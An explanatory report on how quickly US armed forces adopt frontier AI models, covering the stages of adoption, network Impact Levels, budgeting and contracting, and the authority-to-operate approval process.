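# How fast can armed forces absorb frontier AI systems?

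## What does it mean for an armed force to have absorbed an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and then write, summarize, translate or produce computer code on request. A few companies build the leading American ones, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). Armed forces are customers for these models, as banks and hospitals are, and did not commission them. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that it was intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

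An AI model is an unusual thing for a military to buy. An army that buys a tank gets a settled design, which it tests, trains crews on and keeps for decades. Ordinary software is easier to change, but it still comes in numbered versions, and each version behaves much the same for as long as it is in use.

A frontier model is usually a rented service. It runs on machines that belong to the laboratory or a cloud company, and the customer sends it questions and gets answers back. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), published by the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Defense Department's networks, assigns responsibilities when a military office buys software this way. The provider secures the hardware, the operating system and the application. The military customer remains responsible for its own data, its users' identities and any settings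 it controls.

The service also changes quickly. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that "every month this industry changes — maybe every week," as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A new model may phrase things differently, refuse different requests and make different mistakes, and nobody, including the laboratory, can list all the changes. Staff may need to retest instructions they worked out for the old version. Michael said that users of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield data and supporting targeting, had moved from Claude to other models. He said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. The department was in court with Anthropic at the time, so his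 ranking deserves some suspicion, but the users probably did notice a difference.

### Eight stages, and the lag

Absorption is the process from a model's release to its routine use in military work, including approval, integration, training and changes to procedures. It helps to divide this process, and what may follow it, into eight stages.

1. Public release: the laboratory makes the model available to ordinary customers.
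2. Contract: the armed force, or a company that supplies it, acquires the right to use the model.
3. Security authorization: a senior official accepts the risk of running the model on networks of a given sensitivity, which the United States expresses as an Impact Level.
4. Availability: staff can log on and use it.
5. Connection: the model can reach the force's own data and existing tools, such as email, maps or supply records.
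6. Routine use: trained staff use it as a normal part of their work, under procedures that allow for it.
7. Live operations: commanders and their staffs use it while real operations are under way.
8. Changed doctrine and organization: the force rewrites its manuals and rearranges its units and jobs around what such models can do.

The lag is the time from a model's public release to one of the later stages. A figure for it means little without the stage, because "five months" could be the time to a signed contract or to a working tool.

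Suppose an AI company releases a model on 1 March. An imaginary army already has a contract with the company and an approved cloud to run the model in, and its logistics staff get the model in their chat window on 29 March. The defense minister announces that the army has adopted it within a month, which is true if adoption means reaching stage 4. But the model does not yet have access to the army's stock records, which engineers connect only in October. Staff finish their training the following summer, and that winter a brigade uses the model to plan its resupply on a real deployment. The army reaches stage 8 only three years after the release, when it issues a new logistics manual and merges two planning cells.

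By that time the model of 1 March is long out of use, and a dozen or more successors have appeared in the same chat window. So a lag at the later stages applies to a line of models more than to any one of them. Each new version has to go through the early stages again in some form, but the data connections, the training and the manual can carry over if it behaves enough like the old one.

Real announcements blur the stages, as the minister did. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the companies' AI was approved for those networks, that some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details, and that the department gave no date on which anyone could use the models.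 The announcement therefore covered part of stage 3, part of stage 2 and none of stage 4.

A model can be available to staff without being connected to the software they work in. In September 2026 an unnamed official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent about paying for Claude privately and doing in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no API, the interface through which one program uses another. The official could not build agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with several steps, or use the portal's models inside an email inbox. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, not a measurement, and it compares a home computer with government systems in general. In July a GenAI.mil task force had trained Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build agents, which suggests that some staff had tools this official lacked.

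Routine use also requires staff to learn how to work with AI, which no vendor can do for them. Another official told Vincent about refusing to look at any work that the team had not run through AI at least once, partly "to force that learning, because it's a different skill."

The most ambitious American statement of intent covers both ends of the scale. In a 9 January memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered arrangements that would allow the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define "deployed." The word most naturally means stage 4 here, since he wanted staff to have the models, though he also asked for "integration," which suggests stage 5. He also wrote that fitting AI into existing workflows would not be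 enough. The department would have to redesign its workflows, tactics and operational concepts as if AI had existed when they were first designed, which is stage 8. He set no deadline for this redesign, but gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to appoint someone to lead it. He told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the department's common AI programs, to measure the speed of deployment and, separately, how much people use the systems and what effect they have.

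### Networks, Impact Levels and the air gap

A single model can go through stages 3 and 4 several times, because a military has more than one network. The three main US networks in DISA's *DISN Connection Process Guide* are NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified traffic, SIPRNet for Secret and JWICS for Top Secret. US rules classify information as Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and as Top Secret if its disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage.

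For cloud services, the department uses a second scale, the Impact Level (IL), which combines how sensitive the data is with how much harm its loss or exposure would cause. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels.

| Level | Information it covers | Usual route for Defense Department users |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other low-risk unclassified material | The internet |
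| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, meaning unclassified material that a law or policy protects | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet |

The models on GenAI.mil are cleared for Impact Level 5 (IL5). The official scale stops at IL6, and DISA leaves anything above Secret to other rules. Pentagon announcements also mention an "Impact Level 7" for the most highly classified systems, but Breaking Defense calls the term semi-official.

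Authorization at any of these levels takes two decisions. DISA first gives the cloud service a provisional authorization. An official representing the military customer then grants an authority to operate (ATO), accepting the remaining risk for a particular use.

An air gap is the strictest form of separation between networks. The official US definition, reproduced in the Estonian glossary AKIT under *air gap (2)*, requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that data pass between them only by hand, under human control.

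A person at a Secret terminal therefore cannot open ChatGPT, because the commercial version runs in a data center on the public internet and the terminal has no open route to it. Somebody has to build a second installation inside the Secret network, with its own processors, supporting software and copy of the model's weights (the large file of numbers that training produces). DISA requires an IL6 service to run on dedicated infrastructure, separate from everything else the provider operates, but expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. Top Secret work needs another installation.

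Microsoft took 18 months to put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). The work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the system. The model could read files but not learn from them, which Microsoft's William Chappell presented as a safeguard against secrets in one user's questions entering the model and appearing in answers to someone else.

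When the system went live in May 2024, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the authorization of the company's OpenAI service on the Top Secret cloud to early 2025. If this is the same installation, as it appears to be, the system was answering questions for most of a year before stage 3 was complete. The stages usually happen in order, but they don't have to. The same service received IL4 and IL5 approval in September 2024 and IL6 approval in February 2025, each on a different cloud from the Top Secret one.

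Isolation also slows updates. On the internet, a laboratory can replace a model for all its customers overnight. Behind an air gap, the old version stays until somebody carries the new one across and installs it, so the rented service becomes rather like a fixed software package again. Approval in one setting may not extend to another, either. Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that an AI tool with an ATO for the US Army's main network has no automatic permission to run on the disconnected devices that soldiers carry in the field, because each setting needs its own assessment.

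### Four kinds of use

A model's purpose matters as much as where it runs. Hegseth's strategy sorts its projects into warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise," which means running the department itself. Warfighting is too broad a category for measuring delay, because it covers both software that drafts a plan for an officer to read and software that helps steer a missile. Four kinds of use are easier to work with.

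Office work is the most common use and the least military. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists tasks that any large company would recognize, such as summarizing policy documents, drafting procurement papers and preparing compliance checklists. A person usually reads the output before a mistake can do much harm, and the data is unclassified. Even so, ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil until 31 August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release.

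Intelligence and cyber work means analysing secret reports and searching for weaknesses in computer systems, the enemy's or one's own. Much of it takes place on Top Secret networks, where outsiders see little. The lag between a model's public release and its use in this work may even be negative. In May 2026 Breaking Defense relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with significant cyber warfare abilities, before the company had released it to the public.

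In targeting and planning support, a model helps staff find and rank targets or prepare an operation, and people decide what to do with the output. One example is Maven, where Claude was already in use on classified networks before the dispute between Anthropic and the department. Another is a project that Scale AI took on, with Microsoft as a partner, for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Microsoft says the project is meant to digest large volumes of information and produce draft operations plans and orders. Drafting these looks like office work, but errors can end up in an order to troops, and most of the data that makes the drafts useful is classified.

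Of the four kinds of use, AI inside weapons is the least like a chatbot. Courtney gives the example of an AI targeting aid for a ground combat vehicle. The Army office responsible for the vehicle typically manages the aid too, and the vehicle's program shapes the contract and the test plan. The software therefore tends to follow the vehicle's timetable rather than AI laboratories' releases. It may also have to run on a small computer with no network connection, which rules out the largest models. Much of the AI in weapons today consists of narrow systems for tasks such as recognizing objects in images. The speed at which ChatGPT reaches military desktops is thus weak evidence of how fast armed forces can absorb AI into weapons. The distinction between weapons and the other three uses also matters to sellers. Anthropic insisted on two contract terms that the Defense Department rejected, a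 ban on using Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons and a ban on mass surveillance of US citizens.

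## How do budgets and contracts set the pace?

A US military office that wants something new and expensive has to get through three systems, which approve requirements, provide money and manage the purchase. The money system, called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE), grew out of a framework that Robert McNamara set up as defense secretary in 1961. It follows a fixed calendar, and work on a year's budget typically begins more than two years before the Defense Department expects to spend it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). New frontier models appear every few weeks, so a budget request for a specific model would be out of date long before anyone could spend the money.

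### From requirement to delivery

An imaginary US military headquarters decides in May 2024 to buy an AI system for planning supply convoys. Its staff must first write a requirement, a document setting out what the system must do, and persuade their superiors to approve it before seeking money. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, so in May 2024 the Defense Department is spending its 2024 budget and Congress already has the request for 2025. The headquarters therefore aims for the 2026 budget, which takes effect in October 2025.

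When Congress is late with the budget, as it often is, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps money flowing at roughly the old level. In the Defense Department's *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan*, officials complained that long continuing resolutions "prohibit new starts," and a convoy planner would be a new start. The money might therefore not arrive until early 2026, after the headquarters has waited most of two years. Only then can the headquarters sign a contract, usually after a competition between bidders. Development, testing and delivery follow.

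Critics have attacked this calendar for years. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, wrote in 2019 that the process made it harder to adopt digital technology in time. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress created, recommended significant changes after two years of interviews. It argued, according to Breaking Defense, that the timeline can keep the department from buying software and AI as fast as companies release them. Defenders reply that the department can move money between accounts during the year, amend its request or ask Congress for supplemental funding, options that the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* describes. Their argument holds for small sums. An office can often cover a few million dollars of software subscriptions with money it already has, but it can't fund a large system that way year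 after year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, measures how long the costliest weapons take to go from program start to fielding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 75 major programs. Forty-three had reached initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. These programs took 132 months on average. Another 17 had not yet reached it and expected to take 149 months on average, or more than 12 years. The other 15 had no date to report or a classified one. GAO expects the average to rise, partly because several badly delayed programs have yet to set new dates.

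These programs build warships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to buy a chatbot. They are more relevant to AI inside weapons, where the software tends to follow the vehicle's timetable. They also illustrate the danger of fixing requirements early. GAO describes a department that sets cost, schedule and performance targets before design begins, then spends years meeting them and risks delivering something obsolete. One of the worst cases is OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites that is largely a software project. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it before the service's acquisition chief recommended in late 2025 that it be cancelled. GAO had warned in 2019 that the program was not incorporating users' comments and that its list of unsolved problems was growing.

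### Faster routes

In January 2020 the department divided its acquisition rules into six pathways so that offices could choose one to suit each purchase. One of these, the middle tier of acquisition, is for prototypes and equipment that a program can finish within five years. GAO found that programs on this pathway are "not delivering fieldable capabilities faster," and 18 of the 40 expensive programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber also started on the middle tier, but now expects to take 14 years in all.

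That contrast is mildly encouraging for AI. A frontier model is already a finished commercial product when the military first sees it, so the department does not have to wait for it to be developed. But what the military builds around the model, such as a targeting tool that draws on secret data, may need as much development as a new missile.

The Software Acquisition Pathway is the department's procurement route for software, built around frequent releases instead of one final delivery. In the planning phase, a program team works out what users need and writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. In the execution phase, the team delivers a usable first version and keeps improving it in short cycles. In March 2025, Hegseth made this the preferred route for all software in weapon systems. GAO found three of the programs it surveyed using the pathway, up from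 none a year earlier. Two of the three had moved there after their five years on the middle tier ran out. Another 48 programs reported using modern software methods on other pathways, where the rules for requirements generally don't allow for them. GAO surveyed very large weapon programs, though, and smaller software projects may use the pathway far more.

The department announced further reforms in November 2025. It plans to manage weapons in groups instead of one program at a time, and Congress has since told it to put more emphasis on buying commercial products. The department acknowledged in its strategy that it had no fully funded way to assemble a "kill chain," the set of systems that finds a target and strikes it, from commercial products within 24 months. GAO is cautious about the reforms because the department struggled to carry out earlier ones. In a separate report in June 2026,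 GAO complained that success in weapons buying often means money spent rather than capability delivered.

An office that needs a model soon can skip the pathways and use an other transaction agreement, a US contract type exempt from most procurement rules. The department uses these agreements to buy prototypes quickly. The office can also avoid a new contract by getting the model through a company that already sells to the military, such as a cloud provider or Palantir. The department has used both methods to get frontier models.

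### The agreements of summer 2025

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed four other-transaction agreements with AI companies in the summer of 2025. The Defense Department announced the first, with OpenAI, in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), and the other three, with Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, four weeks later in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The AIQ Phase agreement is evidently the xAI award, since Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI announced its contract the same day.

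Each of the four contracts was for a prototype, with a value of $200 million and an estimated completion date of July 2026. At signing, the department legally committed $1,999,998 to each company, or about $8 million of the $800 million headline total.

The CDAO (2025) described the $200 million as a ceiling and said the awards showed that defense acquisition "can move at the speed of emerging technology." Breaking Defense (2025) was also fairly favorable about the OpenAI agreement, contrasting its one-year schedule with big technology contracts that spread their headline sums over as much as a decade. But by 31 March 2026, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, the agreement's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and its recorded value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

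The extra year may have been planned, because Anthropic described its own agreement from the start as a two-year one. The department may also have used OpenAI's models more than the small commitment suggests, since it could pay for them through other contracts. Either way, the $200 million figure clearly doesn't measure how much anyone was using them.

The department could get the models without these agreements. The OpenAI agreement came months after Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service won approval at the highest classification level, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Claude came in through Palantir, whose partnership with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business R&D World dates to November 2024, eight months before the CDAO signed with Anthropic directly. Palantir already had approval for classified work, and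 *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes Claude's wide spread in the department to its link with Palantir's technology.

By July 2025 the CDAO was also supplying commercial models to the combatant commands and the Joint Staff through an Army service that runs on Ask Sage's software, and to other staff inside data platforms such as Maven. Price was hardly an obstacle, since in August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA's OpenAI announcement, 2025) and a few days later announced a similar $1 offer for Claude (GSA, 2025).

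When the military buys AI through a middleman, it gets only what the middleman may sell, on terms the middleman and the AI developer have settled between themselves. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is an example. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, OpenAI revised the agreement to let Microsoft's cloud rivals sell its AI to national security customers. OpenAI has since teamed up with Amazon.

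Prototype agreements only postpone the budget problem. To keep what a company has built, the department must find money for it every year. The usual solution is to make it a program of record, which has its own budget line and therefore lasting funding and an owner. A request for a new line goes into the same two-year queue as the convoy planner.

### An AI program on paper

Signing a contract quickly helps less if the program then has no instructions for dealing with AI. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Software Acquisition Pathway provides those instructions. Following real programs would have taken years and required access to internal documents, so they invented two programs instead.

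The first program is a targeting system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator. It has to run near the front line with poor communications. The second, which serves as a control, is a conventional flight planner that works out fuel-efficient routes from aircraft performance, weather and airspace restrictions. If the guidance fails both programs, the problem is with the pathway in general, and if it fails only the targeting system, the problem has to do with AI.

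Lugo and Davis divided each program's planning phase into five episodes. For each episode, they identified the documents the program team must write, then looked for instructions on what to put in them. Their list of rules and guidance has 20 documents. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct order, role, trigger or content requirement, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to follow consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful.

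| Episode | Rating for the targeting AI | What the guidance lacks | Why the flight planner manages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Required detail on the origin, labeling and versions of training data | Its data already has known owners and update routines |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if staff find the CDAO's separate advice on AI | Ordinary software tests are enough |
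| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record tying each release to its data, model weights and settings | Ordinary version control is enough |
| Upkeep after delivery | Partial | Thresholds for drift, and triggers for retraining or a new authorization | Updates are predictable |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review to check that people can override the system | Staff can check a route against known inputs |

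Drift is a model's loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in its training data. For instance, a targeting model trained on summer images may do worse in snow. The White House budget office tells agencies to monitor AI after they buy it, but none of the guidance specifies how much worse a model must get before somebody has to retrain it. An office that knows it needs a threshold could write its own.

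The traceability gap would matter most after a mistake. If the system recommended the wrong target, investigators might not be able to tell whether someone had broken into the software, poisoned the training data or tampered with the model. They also might not be able to restore an earlier version they knew was sound. The data gap could make retraining impossible in practice, because nobody was responsible for keeping the labels and records.

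One analyst, the author with acquisition experience, assigned all the study's ratings, and another expert might have graded some differently. Lugo and Davis looked only at planning and did not measure delay. They warn that their findings may apply less to simpler purchases such as GenAI.mil. Still, their targeting system resembles the kind of AI the department spends heavily on. They put the department's 2026 budget for autonomy and AI at $13.4 billion, with drones and maritime systems among the largest categories.

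Vague guidance probably doesn't slow the first delivery, and an office with fewer instructions may even finish planning sooner. Problems start with the second version, because the pathway has no rule for whether a new model is a routine update or a change big enough to need fresh testing. Lugo and Davis fear that teams will treat major model changes as ordinary software updates. A cautious team could make the opposite mistake and retest everything. An office that rents a frontier model has no training data to label, but it has to make this decision more often than anyone else.

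Lugo and Davis want an AI branch of the pathway, with a required annex on data and written triggers for retraining, rollback and reauthorization. This would add paperwork at the start but reduce arguments later.

### What the January 2026 memorandum orders

In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange a schedule with AI vendors that would meet his 30-day target, and added that this "shall be a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition." A company's ability to deliver quickly should therefore weigh heavily when the department chooses between models. He also gave the CDAO 90 days to make "model objectivity" a primary criterion. Whether the department has met the 30-day target depends on the release and arrival dates of particular models.

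He backed the target with reporting requirements. The memorandum lists seven "pace-setting projects," including GenAI.mil, and each had six months to demonstrate something to its intended users. The CDAO must report monthly to the deputy secretary on how fast each project deploys its systems. The services, commands and agencies each had to pick at least three more projects, which the CDAO ranks by speed and impact.

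Hegseth also listed the "blockers" he wanted removed, including obstacles to data sharing, authorizations to operate, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements," meaning the department's own rules but not acts of Congress. Anyone who refuses the CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth pointed to funding from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the large spending and tax law of 2025, and from a central reserve, so the first projects avoid the two-year wait.

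Two other instructions concern contract terms. Every contract for AI services was to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July 2026, so that vendors could not forbid legal uses. Program managers must also require modular designs with documented connections, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The public text sets no test that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one, a gap that Lugo and Davis also found in the older guidance.

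### Which delays can a contract clause remove?

A contract can give the military the right to each new model as it comes out, without renegotiating, and require the company to deliver it to the government's cloud by a set date. It can also let the military return to the previous version. The White House budget office's guidance from April 2025 recommends terms of this kind, including performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. The modular-design rule could be especially useful, because it would let an office change models without rebuilding the tool around them.

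Contract terms can also cause delays. If a company refuses them, as Anthropic did when it would not accept "all lawful uses," the department has to replace a model its staff already depend on.

No contract clause can make the government do its own part faster. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than 14 months after OpenAI signed its agreement. A 30-day clause might have obliged OpenAI to deliver every new model promptly, but testing the model's security, installing it on an isolated network or connecting it to military data would have taken just as long. The Barrier Removal Board could shorten some of this work by waiving internal rules, though that would mean accepting more risk. Neither the board nor a contract can release money that Congress has not appropriated or lift the ban on new starts under a continuing resolution.

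The department has also been losing the people who do this work. Between January and June 2025 it approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 percent of its workforce, for a resignation program. Of the 48 weapon programs GAO surveyed, 37 reported staff cuts. One said it takes eight months to a year to hire someone from outside government, get them a security clearance and teach them enough about the program to be useful.

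## What must happen before a model may run on a military network?

Even with a contract in place, the Defense Department can't run a model on its networks until a senior official signs an authority to operate (ATO). The requirement comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its systems. The department delegates that duty through its chief information officer and the services to authorizing officials, each responsible for a particular mission or technology. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of them, according to *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026).

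A company cannot apply for approval by itself. The Department of Defense (DoD) chief information officer tells small businesses that the process "cannot begin without an interested DoD party." A DoD office must want the product and appoint a program manager to take it through the process.

### The seven steps

The procedure is the Risk Management Framework, which a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), maintains for the whole government. The framework centers on controls. Each control is a single safeguard, such as encrypting stored data, logging every user's activity or writing a rule for who gets an account.

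| Step | Who does most of it | What they do | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The service's information and risk officials, with the program office | Set priorities, risk tolerance and local rules | Policies, templates, a statement of the system's purpose |
| Categorize | The system's owner and the authorizing official | Judge the harm if someone leaked, altered or blocked the data | A risk category and, for cloud services, an Impact Level |
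| Select | The program office and contractor, with the official's approval | Choose controls from NIST's catalog of more than 1,000 | An agreed list, usually of several hundred |
| Implement | The contractor | Build the safeguards and write the operating procedures | A System Security Plan, with evidence such as scan results |
| Assess | The official's assessors or an outside firm | Check that the controls exist and work | A Security Assessment Report |
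| Authorize | The authorizing official | Weigh the remaining risk and sign or refuse | An ATO memo with conditions and an expiry date |
| Monitor | The program office and security staff | Scan the system, track changes and report | Updated scans and records |

Some of these steps require more judgment than the table shows. Impact Levels 4 and 5 (IL4 and IL5) both cover controlled unclassified information, and the choice between them can depend on whether the system counts as a "national security system," which commanders tend to think their own systems are. Carroll found that most programs prepare even their development environments for IL5, whether or not they need to, because moving up a level partway through is worse than starting at the higher one.

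Assessors need to understand the threat, the software and the mission, and few people understand all three. Carroll reports that assessors routinely ask for paperwork about physical hardware for systems that run in a cloud. She expects AI to widen this gap in expertise, because judging a model's training data and architecture is very different from completing a compliance package.

The authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems, with only a handful of staff. Officials are held accountable if a system they approved is breached, but until recently nobody was accountable for delays, so it is safer for an official to ask for one more document than to approve a system.

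A system that handles raw intelligence usually needs a second ATO, because the intelligence agencies have their own chain of authorizing officials, forms, and preferred controls. Planning and targeting tools are more likely than office chatbots to need the second ATO.

### Why a change can reopen the approval

An Air Force authority to operate (ATO) lasts up to three years but can end sooner if the system changes significantly or the threat to it changes (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025, *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*). The official who grants it accepts the risk of one particular arrangement of software, people and procedures, and the evidence on file describes that arrangement. If the program replaces an important part, some of the evidence no longer applies. Katie Arrington, then the Defense Department's acting chief information officer, complained that an ATO is "like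 a snapshot in time," while software changes with every patch.

The rules don't define a major change precisely, and Lugo and Davis found the same gap in the acquisition guidance. When a laboratory releases a new version of a model, the model may be the only part of the system that changes, while the login system, stored data and network connections stay the same.

Carroll writes that a program manager can then either release the update and ask forgiveness later or hold it for months while overworked staff review it.

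Limited funding can also shorten the time an approval lasts. If a program is funded for only one year, the official may limit the ATO to that year, because nobody has promised to pay for security afterward. Prototype agreements are particularly vulnerable to this.

### How long does it take?

Nobody has good figures on how long an ATO takes. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data and found none, either for the whole process or for any single step. The available evidence is mostly people's recollections.

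The most careful attempt to collect them is a Naval Postgraduate School study, written up by Porchia and Finkenstadt. Thirteen students examined the Air Force's process in the fall of 2024, at the Air Force's request. They reviewed the law, regulations and earlier research, including GAO reports. They then interviewed 17 people, mostly from the Air Force and a few from the Navy, including cybersecurity specialists, security managers and program executives. Finally, they mapped every document and decision in the process and asked the interviewees to check the map.

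According to the study, the expected time for the process is 6 to 18 months, though some cases take 24. In one long part of it, staff complete 17 tasks in sequence in eMASS, the department's database of compliance records. These tasks take from weeks to more than six months, depending largely on the quality of the documents.

*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*, Wilson's slide presentation of the same study, describes the bottlenecks in more detail. Most occur in the first phase of the map, which produces 11 documents and involves at least nine agencies. Each document delays the process by one to three weeks on average, often because someone has to check a data point by hand and sends the document back. The final decision should take one to five days, but a surge in applications had created a backlog.

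Wilson's estimate is shorter than the paper's 6 to 18 months. He gives three weeks to six months for the first phase, so adding a few days for the decision brings the total to about six months at most. Time in the backlog and rejected packages may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two estimates.

The interviewees also blamed poor training. Most staff discovered their mistakes only at final approval, partly because each office runs the process differently. In one case, the network defense teams were used to physical servers, and it took six months to identify the gaps in their rules for cloud systems and start fixing them. A Navy security manager reported that the longest delay was the review of documents before approval. This suggests that paperwork takes more time than security testing, though estimates from 17 people aren't enough to establish the proportions.

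Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in June 2026 that the process can take as long as two years and that software and models would be outdated before they reached users, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Two years matches the longest cases in the Naval Postgraduate School study. Stanley was arguing for a faster process, and his figure is a maximum rather than an average.

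Any average is hard to interpret, partly because people start counting at different points. Program managers count from the contract award, contractors from when they receive clear requirements, and authorizing officials from when they receive a complete package. Suppose an office signs a contract in January, the contractor learns the requirements in June, the package is complete the following February and the authorizing official signs in May. The program manager counts 16 months, the contractor 11 and the official three.

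Vendors' averages are also suspect because companies that sell compliance tools or approved hosting benefit if the normal process looks slow and their own looks quick. The quick cases they cite often build on an earlier ATO, while the slow ones are first attempts. *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025), from FedTech, a magazine branded by the technology seller CDW, repeats a working group's estimate that a first ATO takes six months to three years. One contributor to that group's report runs a platform built to avoid the traditional process.

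Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, with timelines of up to 36 months. The maximum from one firm is weak evidence of how long a typical project takes. More than half the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to a portal.

### Reusing earlier approvals

The simplest way to save time is inheritance, in which a new service takes over controls already approved for its host. An application in an approved cloud doesn't need to prove again that the data center has locks on its doors or that the network has a firewall. Carroll says that software designed for one of the military's pre-approved platforms can inherit more than 80 percent of its required controls. Interviewees at US Transportation Command told Porchia and Finkenstadt's team that the figure for their own platform was about 80 percent.

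These figures show the number of controls, not the time needed to approve them, and the remaining fifth of the controls may cause most of the argument. Still, inheritance probably does more than any other remedy to get frontier models onto military networks, because the large laboratories can supply them through clouds the department has already approved.

An authorization to operate (ATO) covers a system used by certain people for a certain mission, so the same software generally needs another ATO for a different mission. Program managers and contractors often mistake an ATO for blanket permission. Products smaller than a complete system can take a lighter route called "Assess Only," in which staff assess the product and add it to the approval of the system it will join. A new model inside an approved service would seem to suit this route, if the authorizing official agrees that it is only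 a component.

The Air Force's Fast Track ATO, which dates from 2019, combines inheritance with short, intensive security testing in place of much of the paperwork. Porchia and Finkenstadt say that this can cut approval time to as little as five weeks. However, they cite a 2018 article from the General Services Administration, a civilian agency, which is weak evidence for what the Air Force achieved because it was published before the Air Force program began.

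The military also reuses work through reciprocity, in which one organization accepts another's security authorization instead of repeating it. In principle, this could save nearly all the work of a second approval. But officials want different controls and forms, and they often can't see whether a usable approval exists because access to authorization packages is so restricted. An official who accepts a colleague's judgment also takes on the risk, with little to gain. Carroll says that program offices frequently give up, start a new package and upload the old documents again by hand.

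Successive reforms have not fixed this. GAO found in 2023 that the department had only partly carried out a recommendation to create a reciprocity process. In the fiscal 2025 defense law, Congress told the department to write a policy requiring officials to accept security analysis that another military component had already authorized. In November 2026 the Army's acting chief information officer, Gabe Chiulli, was still working with the other services to establish reciprocity for a new Army system (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*).

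FedRAMP, the civilian government's approval program for cloud services, is an example of reciprocity on a larger scale. It assesses each service once, against a common standard, and lets hundreds of agencies reuse the result. The Defense Department draws on FedRAMP in its own cloud approvals. But a service has traditionally needed an agency to sponsor it, and agencies told GAO they were unwilling to take on the cost, which could include hiring more staff.

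An overhaul called FedRAMP 20x is meant to replace written descriptions with evidence that computers can read and check. This should help companies enter the government market with unclassified services, but the overhaul doesn't extend to classified networks. FedRAMP's managers consider hiring and keeping enough staff their greatest risk. Carroll gives no figure for how much time the overhaul saves the military.

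### Approving the production line

Under a continuous ATO, the authorizing official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and each release that passes the agreed checks can then go live without another signature. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, set up a continuous ATO in 2018. The department's criteria, issued in 2024, require continuous monitoring of controls, active cyber defense and DevSecOps, in which security checks run throughout development instead of at the end.

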